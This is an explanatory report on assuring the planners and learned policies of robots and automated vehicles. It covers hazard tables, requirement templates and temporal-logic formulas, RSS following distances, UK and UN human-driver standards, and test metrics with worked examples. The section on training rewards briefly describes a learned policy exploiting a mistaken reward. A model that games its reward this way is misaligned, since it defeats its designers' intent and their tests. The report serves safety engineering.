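# Assuring the decision-making components of AI systems: how planners and learned policies are specified, measured and tested

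## What a decision-making component is and what assuring one means

Many AI systems have a decision-making component, the part that selects an action based on the system's estimate of its surroundings. In a delivery robot it picks a way round an obstacle, in an automatic insulin pump it sets the infusion rate, and in a software assistant built on a language model it picks the next program to run. Assuring this component means building well-founded confidence that it will choose acceptably in the conditions its makers had in mind. This is harder when the decision rule was produced by training rather than written by a person.

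The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who assure robots, uses "decision" to mean a choice that a person might otherwise have made and that needs some understanding of the situation, such as stopping at a red light. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is merely automatic under this definition. The glossary acknowledges that all software decides in a loose sense, since every program takes one branch rather than another, and that the line between the two senses is not sharp.

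### Sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes autonomous systems as repeating four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. It illustrates the first two with a barometer. Measuring air pressure is sensing, and working out altitude from that pressure, with corrections for temperature and weather, is understanding. The measured and derived facts together make up the system's world model. A drone might then decide to climb, and act by speeding up its rotors. The climb changes the pressure at the barometer, and the cycle starts again.

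Understanding and deciding can be hard to tell apart. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, distinguish them with two examples. For a mobile robot, detecting a static object is understanding, and choosing whether to slow down or change course is a decision. For a medical device, classifying a patient's vital signs is understanding, and choosing whether to increase the medication is a decision. Leaving the dose unchanged is also a decision, since delayed treatment can harm the patient.

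Separating perception from decision-making helps an investigator locate the fault after an accident. Suppose a robot drives into a box. If its belief state, which is what the system takes to be true of its surroundings, did not include the box, driving on was a sensible choice based on bad information, and the sensors or perception software need repair. If the belief state did include the box, the decision-making component is at fault. McDermid and colleagues therefore want analysts to look for decisions that would be undesirable even with a perfect world model. World models are never perfect, however, so this search will miss some bad decisions, such as driving at full speed on the basis of one doubtful "clear" reading.

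The meaning of "decision" varies, even within the University of York. The university's glossary counts telling a person from a lamp-post as a decision, but under the distinction Hawkins and colleagues draw, it is understanding. The narrower usage is more helpful for testing because understanding and deciding fail in different ways and need different repairs.

Some systems have no visible line between understanding a situation and deciding what to do. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks that play Atari video games. One network took 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images as input and produced a score for each possible joystick move. Any information it had about the game was somewhere in the numbers between input and output, so testers of such a system mostly have to judge understanding and deciding together.

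### Four kinds of decision-maker

When a robot carrying parcels along an office corridor finds something in its way, it can drive on, slow down, go round or stop. How it chooses depends on how its makers built its decision-making component.

A program with written rules checks a list of conditions in order and acts on the first that holds. For example, one rule might be to stop if an object lies within two metres on the planned path, and another to go around the object if it is still there after ten seconds. An engineer can identify the line that caused any stop.

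Instead of a list, a search-based planner has a model containing a map, the available actions, and the effects and cost of each action. Starting from the present state, the planner tries sequences of actions in the model and keeps the lowest-cost one that reaches the goal. The robot carries out the first step or two and plans again if the corridor has changed. A choice such as passing on the left follows from the map and the costs, not from a written rule, so if the map shows a doorway as wider than it is, the planner can produce a bad plan even when the search works correctly.

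A policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) is usually a neural network, a function with anywhere from thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training the robot, most often a simulated one, tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates two main families of methods. Value-based methods learn a score for each action and choose the action with the highest score, while policy-based methods learn the probabilities of the actions directly. In both cases, the trained network maps a situation to an action without searching. Some systems combine learning with search, using a model to look ahead at the moment of decision. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the search and planning community also calls a policy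 a contingency plan, a fitting name because a policy gives an action for every state and not just one route.

A language model that acts through tools receives text containing the goal, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far. It continues that text one fragment at a time, usually sampling each fragment from a probability distribution. When the continuation contains a tool call in the agreed format, such as "drive to room 12", a surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result, and the model continues from there. The model may first write a plan, which becomes part of the record, but nothing forces its later tool calls to follow that plan.

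### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

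Now suppose a person is standing in the robot's corridor, and the robot can either squeeze past or wait. Squeezing past succeeds with probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 10 for the delivery. With probability 0.1, the robot hits the person, receives a reward of −50, and the run ends. Each step of waiting gives a reward of −1, after which the person has moved on with probability 0.5. If the person has moved, the robot drives through at the next step and earns the reward of 10. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9.

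The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. A robot that waits twice and then delivers has a return of $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2$. The value of a policy in a given state is the average return over all the runs that could follow from there. Always squeezing past has the value

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4.$$

For waiting until the corridor clears, the value $V$ appears on both sides, because half the time the robot finds itself back where it started:

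$$V = -1 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5\,V), \quad\text{so}\quad V \approx 6.4.$$

Waiting is the better policy, but squeezing might well look better in a few trials. Nine in ten squeezing runs return 10, while the best possible waiting run returns 8. Someone who watches five squeezing runs has a 59% chance of seeing no collision.

The ranking also depends on the number chosen for a collision. If that number were −20 instead of −50, squeezing past would have a value of 7 and become the optimal policy, even though it causes a collision in one of every ten attempts. A training algorithm that found this policy would have correctly optimized the reward its designers specified, so the mistake would be in the reward.

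When the probabilities are known, all this takes a line of algebra, and a computer can do the same for far larger problems. RL is for cases where the probabilities are unknown and the agent has to learn the values by trial and error. Real robots also seldom see the whole state. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the partially observable MDP, in which the surroundings still behave as an MDP but the agent observes them only partly, so it has to act on a belief about who is round the corner.

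### The vocabulary of assurance

The University of York glossary defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property". To justify that confidence, people gather evidence and arrange it into an argument. When the property is safety, the result is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, calls for both favourable evidence and unfavourable evidence, which testers gather by deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. If they find none, the primer suggests that they may not have looked hard enough.

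Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one. Suppose the specification requires the parcel robot to keep half a metre from any person. Verification means showing that the robot always does so, and validation means checking whether half a metre is enough when a child runs out of an office. The robot whose designers gave a collision a reward of −20 would pass verification against its reward but fail validation badly.

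Both kinds of check apply to an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a domain description listing only "walls" and "doors" for an office robot is not detailed enough, because some sensors, such as laser scanners, cannot detect translucent ones. Evidence from an office with wooden doors would be of little use for judging how the robot performs in one with glass doors.

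A test also needs a test oracle, which is whatever distinguishes right behaviour from wrong. In an example from *Gimitest* (2026), a simulated spaceship starts high up with little fuel, and the oracle checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines a test case as a starting state and a key that fixes all the simulator's random events. Its oracle takes the whole resulting trajectory and returns pass or fail, so, like the spaceship oracle, it does not judge individual actions.

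### Why ordinary software assurance fits a learned policy badly

To assure conventional software, engineers break a broad requirement into narrower ones and write code for each. A test of the code then counts as evidence for the broad requirement. According to the Dstl paper, the connection between requirements, code and tests is much looser in AI-based systems, where requirements may be vague to begin with. Engineers can still produce individual pieces of evidence, but these do not combine as well to support the broad requirement.

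A learned policy has no line-by-line specification for a reviewer to read. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a shift from coded logic to learned logic. The smaller of the two Atari networks that Schaul and colleagues examined had 1.7 million parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. The designers did write the reward, but a reward determines behaviour only indirectly, as the corridor example shows. It is also not easy to trace a particular choice back to a reason, which *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) raises as a particular concern for safety-critical uses.

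An image classifier that labels a cat as a dog is wrong whatever happens next, and some actions can be judged the same way. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, which should never select "forward". A tester can check that choice without simulating what follows. But whether squeezing past a person was a bad choice can't be judged from the action alone, because it depends on how often the action ends in a collision and on what the alternatives would have led to. Mazouni and colleagues found that most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls to the network, so it leaves out the sequence of actions.

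The sequence matters all the more because a policy influences which states it meets. A robot that steers one centimetre too close to the wall at each step can stay within tolerance every time and still scrape the wall after thirty steps. Marzari and colleagues note more generally that a policy can be robust at every step yet become unsafe over a long run as errors compound. The policy's influence also limits the data. If a robot always waits, its logs contain no moment in which it is wedged between a person and the wall, so they cannot show what a less cautious successor would do there. These problems also affect hand-written rules, because they come from acting repeatedly in a world that responds, not from learning itself.

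Retraining poses a problem specific to learned policies. Schaul and colleagues measured how often a game-playing network's preferred action changed during training. In a typical run, a single update of the weights, computed from one small batch of experience, changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same changes in states outside the batch used for the update.

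These figures come from value-based agents, mostly on Atari games, and the 10% figure does not apply to every agent. Schaul and colleagues saw much less churn with a training method that pushes the scores of rival actions further apart. Even so, the late-training rate of 5% per update is a problem for testers. Suppose a team has confirmed that a policy chooses correctly in 200 situations, and then trains it a little more. One further update would change the choice in about ten of them, while the average score might not move. Some of the changes may be harmless, but the team cannot know which without running the tests again. With conventional code, an engineer can often trace what an edit affects and rerun only the relevant tests. An update to a network can change every weight at once, which leaves little alternative to following the Dstl advice to re-test whenever the data, the algorithm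 or the hardware changes.

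## Turning hazards into requirements on decisions

A team must decide which choices are unsafe before it can test for them. Hazard analysis identifies these choices, so it provides the first kind of evidence in an assurance effort. It produces a list of situations in which a particular choice could hurt someone, with the reasoning behind each entry. A reviewer can use the list to check whether the engineers searched for unsafe choices systematically or only wrote down the ones that came to mind, but the list is not evidence that a policy chooses well.

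### From a scenario to a table of decisions

Hawkins and colleagues describe one such search in the second stage of their guidance. The analysts choose an operating scenario, such as the parcel robot's trip from reception to an office, define where it begins and ends, and break it into steps. Some steps are understanding points, which the analysts phrase as yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is an obstacle in the planned path. Others are decision points, where the robot must make a choice, such as whether to slow down. The analysts also note every step that may bring the robot into contact with its surroundings, including people not involved in the delivery.

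At each decision point the analysts list the options. A robot with an object in its path can continue at its current speed, continue more slowly, change path, or stop and wait. The analysts cross these options with two facts that may disagree, namely whether the object is really there and whether the robot's belief state includes it. Each combination gets a row and an outcome. The guidance prints these nine:

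| Row | Object in path | Object in belief state | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Continue at current speed | Collision |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Continue at reduced speed | Less severe collision |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Change path, keeping a safe separation | Safe |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction hazard |
| 5 | Yes | No | Continue at current speed | Collision |
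| 6 | Yes | No | Continue at reduced speed | Less severe collision |
| 7 | Yes | No | Change path | Not possible |
| 8 | Yes | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction hazard |
| 9 | No | No | Continue at current speed | Safe |

In rows 1 to 4 the belief state is correct, so any bad outcome comes from the choice. Driving on hits the object, and slowing down only softens the impact. Going round is safe. Stopping prevents the collision but leaves the robot standing in a corridor, where it could block people trying to leave during a fire alarm.

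In rows 5 to 8 the robot has not detected the object, and driving on ends in the same collision. The guidance rules out a change of path here, presumably because the robot has no reason to go round an object that is absent from its belief state. The guidance allows the robot to stop, although the robot would have no more reason to do that. In row 9 the path is clear, the belief state is correct and the robot drives on safely.

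Two true states, two belief states and four options would make sixteen rows, so the printed table is only an extract. The most important omission is the phantom object, which is in the belief state but not in the corridor. Hawkins and colleagues cover that case with a car at a roundabout that stops unexpectedly for a cyclist who exists only in its belief state, and the vehicle behind may run into it. That is usually less severe than hitting a cyclist, but it makes stopping a hazard too. An insulin pump has no safe default either, because raising, lowering, maintaining and stopping the infusion are each dangerous at some blood-sugar level. A general rule of stopping when in doubt therefore can't replace the analysis.

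The analysts then consider how badly each outcome could hurt someone. If the object in the corridor is an adult, a collision will likely cause a bruise, but a small child could suffer broken bones. A wet floor makes braking less effective, so even a robot that slows down may hit harder than expected.

Hawkins and colleagues write each hazard in a fixed form that combines the scenario, the state of the surroundings and the decision. For example, the robot is following a planned path, a static object is in the path, and the robot maintains its speed and direction. They leave the belief state out of this description because they treat it as a possible cause of the hazard, not part of it. Rows 1 and 5 therefore give the same hazard, although they need different repairs.

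An independent expert can review the finished list, or the team can simulate the scenarios to look for situations missing from it. Because its columns are true-or-false, the table has no row for a robot that is 60% confident that it sees an object at three metres, or for one that detects the object half a second too late. The table also doesn't show how often each situation occurs, and it treats one decision at a time, while the wall-scraping robot in section 1 went wrong through thirty small decisions in a row.

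### An earlier version, tested on delivery robots

*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) sets out a closely related method, Decision Safety Analysis. Analysts follow five steps: they identify the relevant features of the surroundings, find the decision points and their options, list the combinations of actual state, believed state and option, label the outcomes, and define mitigations. In the later guidance, mitigations have their own stage.

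The method was applied to parcel robots in a three-storey university building. In the worked example, a robot approaches a blind corner with a static object beyond it. The table has fourteen rows and includes phantom corners. It led to six requirements, one of which limits the robot to 0.25 metres per second as it approaches a blind corner. Another makes the building's own control system enforce low speeds near such corners, which protects people even when the robot fails to detect the corner. That works only for permanent corners. A bag left against a desk can create a temporary one, so the robot also has to detect, perhaps with a depth camera, that its view is shorter than normal at that spot.

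When the corner is real, Osborne and colleagues' table labels stopping "safe but inefficient", while the table in the later guidance flags a possible obstruction. This matters because Osborne and colleagues use the label to decide which steps to examine further in a targeted hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to a step and ask what would happen. Osborne and colleagues include only steps that could contribute to a hazardous outcome, so a blocked corridor that analysts have labelled as merely inefficient is not examined further.

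This filtering saves a lot of work. Osborne and colleagues also ran a full HAZOP on every step, which produced 834 lines of analysis but no new requirements on the robots. Their own method had already yielded 32 requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building. The result is encouraging, but the same team carried out both analyses, on one system in a controlled building, and both started from the same description of the robot's tasks. If that description left out guide dogs, for example, both analyses would probably have missed them. Osborne and colleagues do not yet claim that the method generalises.

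### From a hazard to a sentence and a formula

A requirement states what the system must do to avoid a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues recommend sentence templates to keep requirements unambiguous. A requirement that always holds takes the form "The robot shall …". Other requirements begin with "When" if a trigger sets them off, "While" if they apply throughout some state, and "Where" if they are for systems with an optional feature. Requirements for unwanted events, such as failures, take the form "If …, then the robot shall …". Engineers can combine these templates, for example by using "While" and "When" together to require a moving robot to sound a warning if someone is present.

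For the hazard of a robot that keeps moving towards a static object, the "When" template gives the requirement "When a static object lies within two metres on the planned path, the robot shall stop or switch to a clear path within one second." The distance and time limit are illustrative values chosen for this report.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, makes the sentence precise enough for a computer to check. Let $d$ be the distance in metres along the planned path to the nearest static object on it, and let $v$ be the robot's speed. The requirement becomes

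$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(d \le 2 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}\,(v = 0 \,\lor\, d > 2)\bigr).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", $\mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}$ means "at some moment within the next second", and $\lor$ means "or". Switching to a clear path satisfies the last part because the nearest object on the new path, if there is one, is more than two metres away. A program can check every simulated run against this formula and score how narrowly the run passed or failed.

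Writing the formula exposes a loophole in the sentence. A robot that halts for an instant every second and creeps forward in between would satisfy both, right up to the moment of contact. A second formula closes it:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(d \le 0.3 \rightarrow v = 0).$$

The wording of the trigger also matters. If the engineers had written "When the robot detects a static object", a robot that missed the object would comply with the requirement while driving into it. Hawkins and colleagues avoid this by first stating top-level requirements in terms of behaviour visible from outside the system, then dividing them among the components. For example, the perception software might be required to detect objects by a certain distance, and the decision-making component to respond in a certain way once an object is in the belief state. McDermid and colleagues keep these as two separate sets of safety requirements,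 one for understanding and one for deciding.

The obstruction hazard needs a separate requirement, for example: "If the robot has stood in a corridor for 30 seconds, then the robot shall move to the nearest passing place." This can conflict with the first requirement when objects block the corridor on both sides. The engineers have to decide in advance which requirement takes priority, because otherwise training will produce a policy that follows whichever one earns more reward.

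Sometimes avoiding a difficult decision is easier than specifying the right answer. For instance, Hawkins and colleagues allow for a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions that applies after a failure. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could continue to a safe place at low speed, so that its short-range sensors still reach far enough ahead.

### How much distance is enough

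The guidance also gives the example of an automated vehicle, which must keep sufficient distance from the vehicle in front to have time to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. To test this requirement, engineers must first express "sufficient" in metres. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for doing this.

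The RSS rule for following distance assumes a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately, and it must still stop short of the front car. The minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\max}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\,\right]_+ .$$

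$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than $a_{\max}$ during that time, then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

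Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and maximum braking of 8 m/s² for the front car. Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m},$$

or about two seconds of travel. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car can count on only 3 m/s² of braking, perhaps because the road is wet, the gap grows to about 59 metres. If it can count on 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 13 metres.

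A car can't always keep this distance, because another driver may cut in. RSS therefore also specifies a proper response. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder within its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again. RSS is proven to prevent collisions if every road user responds properly. The "responsibility" in its name is responsibility for a collision, which falls on whoever fails to respond properly.

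The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. The following-distance rule assumes that the front car never decelerates faster than $b_{\max}$, but it can if it crashes into something. The rule also assumes that the rear car's brakes deliver at least $b_{\min}$ and that its measurements of speed and distance are correct. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to validate and document assumptions of this kind, including braking performance and road friction.

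Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examined the physics in 2019 and found several difficulties. Slopes, curves and road surface all affect braking, and they can change while a car is already braking hard. Setting the parameters for the worst combination may require gaps so large that the car can hardly drive in traffic. They also pointed out that the formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, while a collision can happen earlier. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes immediately at 8 m/s² behind a lorry at 10 m/s that brakes at only 2 m/s². The stopping distances are 56.25 and 25 metres, so the formula requires a gap of 31.25 metres. But the car gains 33.3 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry while both are still moving. They extended the formula to cover such cases.

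Another objection to RSS is that it promises only that a car will not cause collisions. The car can still be in many collisions caused by others, which an attentive driver can often avoid.

### When the specification is the problem

A system can meet all its requirements and still hurt someone. Suppose the parcel robot stops correctly for all static objects on its path. An office door beside the path swings open, and the robot hits the person coming out. No part failed and the software did what the engineers specified, but they had not considered that a door might open.

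ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, calls this an insufficiency of specification. The term covers a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs, in this example the opening door. The standard separates this from a performance insufficiency, a technical limitation such as a laser scanner's inability to detect glass. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a crashed processor. McDermid and colleagues describe ISO 21448 as concerned with showing that a vehicle's nominal behaviour is safe, meaning its behaviour when everything works as designed.

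The two insufficiencies need different remedies in a learned policy. More training may help a policy that performs poorly against a good specification, but if the specification is wrong, more training only makes the policy better at the wrong task. The reward of −20 for a collision in section 1 was an error in the specification.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can write an exhaustive list of scenarios for a setting as open as a city street. They suggest checking the list against recordings from systems already operating, since any recorded situation without a matching scenario reveals a gap. They also expect some of a requirement's meaning to remain implicit until engineers have to spell it out for later design choices, which is one reason their process repeatedly returns to the hazard analysis.

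### Human yardsticks in law

All these requirements depend on how safe is safe enough, which engineering guidance mostly leaves open. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, sets developers the objective of defining acceptably safe behaviour, and the York guidance takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input from elsewhere. For road vehicles, legislators have increasingly set the standard by comparison with a human driver.

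Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation paper published in June, proposes ten such principles. Vehicles should respond to hazards proactively, adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. The paper argues that the "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines, while industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher one or could measure it.

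The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. Few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain, so according to *Automated vehicles*, there are unlikely to be enough data for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. Collision counts also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a new vehicle. Examiners can observe a vehicle's behaviour before that decision, in simulation, on a track or on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, modelled on a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

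Behavioural standards suit the assessment of decisions because an examiner can apply them to a single manoeuvre. Their weakness is that good behaviour may not lead to good outcomes. The paper reasons that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as such drivers. That may not hold, because the paper also accepts that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, and a standard based on human virtues could easily miss a mistake no human would make. Measuring only average outcomes can miss bad driving. A fleet could halve total deaths and still regularly drive in ways that would land a human driver in court. Koopman and Widen argue that a lower average risk is not enough, and that an acceptable vehicle must also avoid driving negligently and shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

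ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supports the draft principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The principles were still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026, a date also given in Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". It also requires manufacturers to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, a test similar to the one in existing European Union rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the rules. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July,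 however, the regulation legally counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. It is not in force as of early December 2026 and could take effect at the end of January 2027.

Officials were still revising the accompanying guidance in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. One proposed amendment, which the site summarises in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, and no single approach would be preferred. Two manufacturers could therefore cite the same concept but choose different values for $\rho$ and $b_{\min}$, which would lead to different following distances.

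## Measures of correct and robust decisions

Once a requirement has definite numbers in it, testers can count how often a policy breaks it. Over $N$ test runs,

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{number of runs in which the policy breaks the rule}}{N}.$$

Some testers calculate the violation rate per step or kilometre instead of per run. Mazouni and colleagues describe a verification tool, ProVe, for which the violation rate is the share of a policy's possible inputs that lead to a forbidden choice. This share can differ widely from the rate in operation. If a parcel robot chooses wrongly only when someone stands in a doorway, those situations might make up 1% of its possible inputs but 10% of its working day. Neither figure reflects severity. If the robot must stay at least half a metre from people, passing someone at 0.49 metres adds as much to the count as knocking them over.

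Breaking a rule can be the right decision. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, give the example of a car that briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They also compare a car that speeds because its belief about the limit is wrong with one that speeds because this looks like the only way to avoid an accident. A violation rate counts both equally, although only the first car needs its belief state corrected. German law at the time allowed neither, they note, so the specification has to state whether such exceptions count as violations.

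### Plans, regret and experts

Some planners produce a whole sequence of actions before anything moves, and testers can check that sequence on its own. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it changes. Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $s_i$ the state after action $a_i$. A plan $a_1,\dots,a_n$ is valid if

$$\text{pre}(a_i)\ \text{holds in}\ s_{i-1}\ \text{for every}\ i, \quad\text{and the goal holds in}\ s_n.$$

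The plan "drive into room 12, hand over the parcel" is invalid if the door is shut and driving in requires an open door. Adding "open the door" as the first step makes it valid. A program can check the plan step by step and identify the action that fails. But a valid plan can still be inefficient, for example by visiting every floor on the way, and the check covers only what the model contains. If no precondition concerns people, a plan that goes through a crowd can still be valid.

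Regret measures how much better the policy could have done:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, s) = V^*(s) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best value any policy can achieve from state $s$. In the corridor example from section 1, waiting has a value of 6.4 and squeezing past has a value of 4, so squeezing has a regret of 2.4. Regret also exposes a robot that never breaks a rule because it never leaves its charger, which a violation rate would miss.

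Regret is hard to measure because $V^*$ is rarely known outside small examples. One approach that Mazouni and colleagues review counts a policy as faulty if another policy does better. Finding a better policy proves that the regret is above zero, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it is zero. Any mistake in the reward also makes the regret wrong. For example, if the reward for a collision is set to −20, squeezing past has a regret of zero and the cautious robot has a regret of 0.6.

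Teams without a trustworthy reward often compare the policy with an expert. For separate choices they report the share of situations in which both pick the same action. For driving they usually report the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned positions $x_t$ and the expert's positions $x_t^{E}$:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t - x_t^{E}\rVert.$$

Suppose an expert steers one metre to the left of a box. A robot that passes one metre to the right is two metres from the expert's path at that point. A robot that drives straight into the box is only one metre from that path, so it gets the better score if the measure is distance from the expert's path.

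*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of error with driving scores from a simulator in which the planner's choices affect what happens next. Across seven planners, the rank correlation was −0.36, and the planner closest to the expert had the second-worst driving score. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship (p = 0.43), but *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tested 83 planners and found almost no correlation.

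### Outcomes and rewards as evidence

A fair test of a decision is whether it was the best choice given the information the robot had at the time. The outcome of a single run doesn't show this reliably. The parcel robot may be right to wait for the person ahead, even if someone then hurries round the corner and trips over it. Squeezing past is a bad decision even though it ends well nine times in ten. In a simulator, testers can restart from the same state many times, try each option, and compare the full spread of results. This only works if the simulator has roughly the right probabilities.

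The average training reward is a poor acceptance measure, although it is readily available because the training software records it. Rewards add up, so at −50 per collision and 10 per delivery, five extra deliveries offset a collision with a person. Engineers also add reward terms just to speed up learning, such as a small bonus for each metre towards the goal, and these correspond to no requirement. Most importantly, the training algorithm has already searched for policies that score well on this measure. If the reward contains a mistake, the policy has probably exploited it, and the same reward can't reveal that.

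### How close a run came to failing

A pass-or-fail rule gives the same result for a robot that cleared a person by three metres and one that cleared the limit by a centimetre. Safety-margin measures separate them. The best known in driving is time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both carried on as they are. For a car following another in the same lane,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_r - v_f} \quad\text{when } v_r > v_f,$$

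with $v_r$ and $v_f$ again the speeds of the rear and front cars.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planners on recorded drives, includes a check on time to collision. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that it projects the car forward at constant speed and heading from each moment of the run, and the planner passes if the shortest time to collision is above 0.9 seconds. This threshold is low, because a car can pass when it is too close to an obstacle to stop. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s towards a parked van 9.1 metres away passes with a time to collision of 0.91 seconds, but with a half-second response and braking at 8 m/s², it needs 11.25 metres to stop.

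Time to collision also doesn't capture the danger of following too closely when the gap isn't closing. If one car follows another at a distance of five metres and both travel at 20 m/s, the time to collision is infinite, but the RSS formula in section 2 gives a minimum safe gap of about 40 metres at that speed.

Signal temporal logic, a form of the notation used for the requirements in section 2, gives a margin for almost any rule about measured quantities. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, set out the standard robustness score. For the condition $d > 2$ at one moment, the score is $d - 2$. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "at some moment" takes the maximum. Likewise "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" the larger, and "not" flips the sign. So for the rule "distance always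 above 2 m",

$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - 2).$$

If a robot's distance readings are 6, 3.5, 2.4 and 4 metres, the margins above the 2-metre limit are 4, 1.5, 0.4 and 2 metres. The score is the smallest margin, 0.4, so the run passes. But if the sensor reads 0.5 metres too long, the true distances are 5.5, 3, 1.9 and 3.5 metres and the true score is −0.1, so the robot broke the rule even though its log recorded a pass.

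*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) restates the theorem that a positive score guarantees that the run satisfied the rule and a negative score guarantees that it did not. If the score is 0.4, errors smaller than 0.4 metres at each reading cannot change the verdict. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) generalises this by deriving a lower bound on the score from a known limit on how far the signal can deviate. An engineer whose sensor is accurate to half a metre should therefore want a score above 0.5.

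Lindemann and Dimarogonas proposed replacing the minimum with an average, which is easier for a controller to optimize. In the example, the average margin is about 2.0 on the readings and 1.5 on the true distances, so it stays well above zero even though the robot breaks the rule. Lindemann and Dimarogonas acknowledge this drawback and add separate constraints to their controller to compensate.

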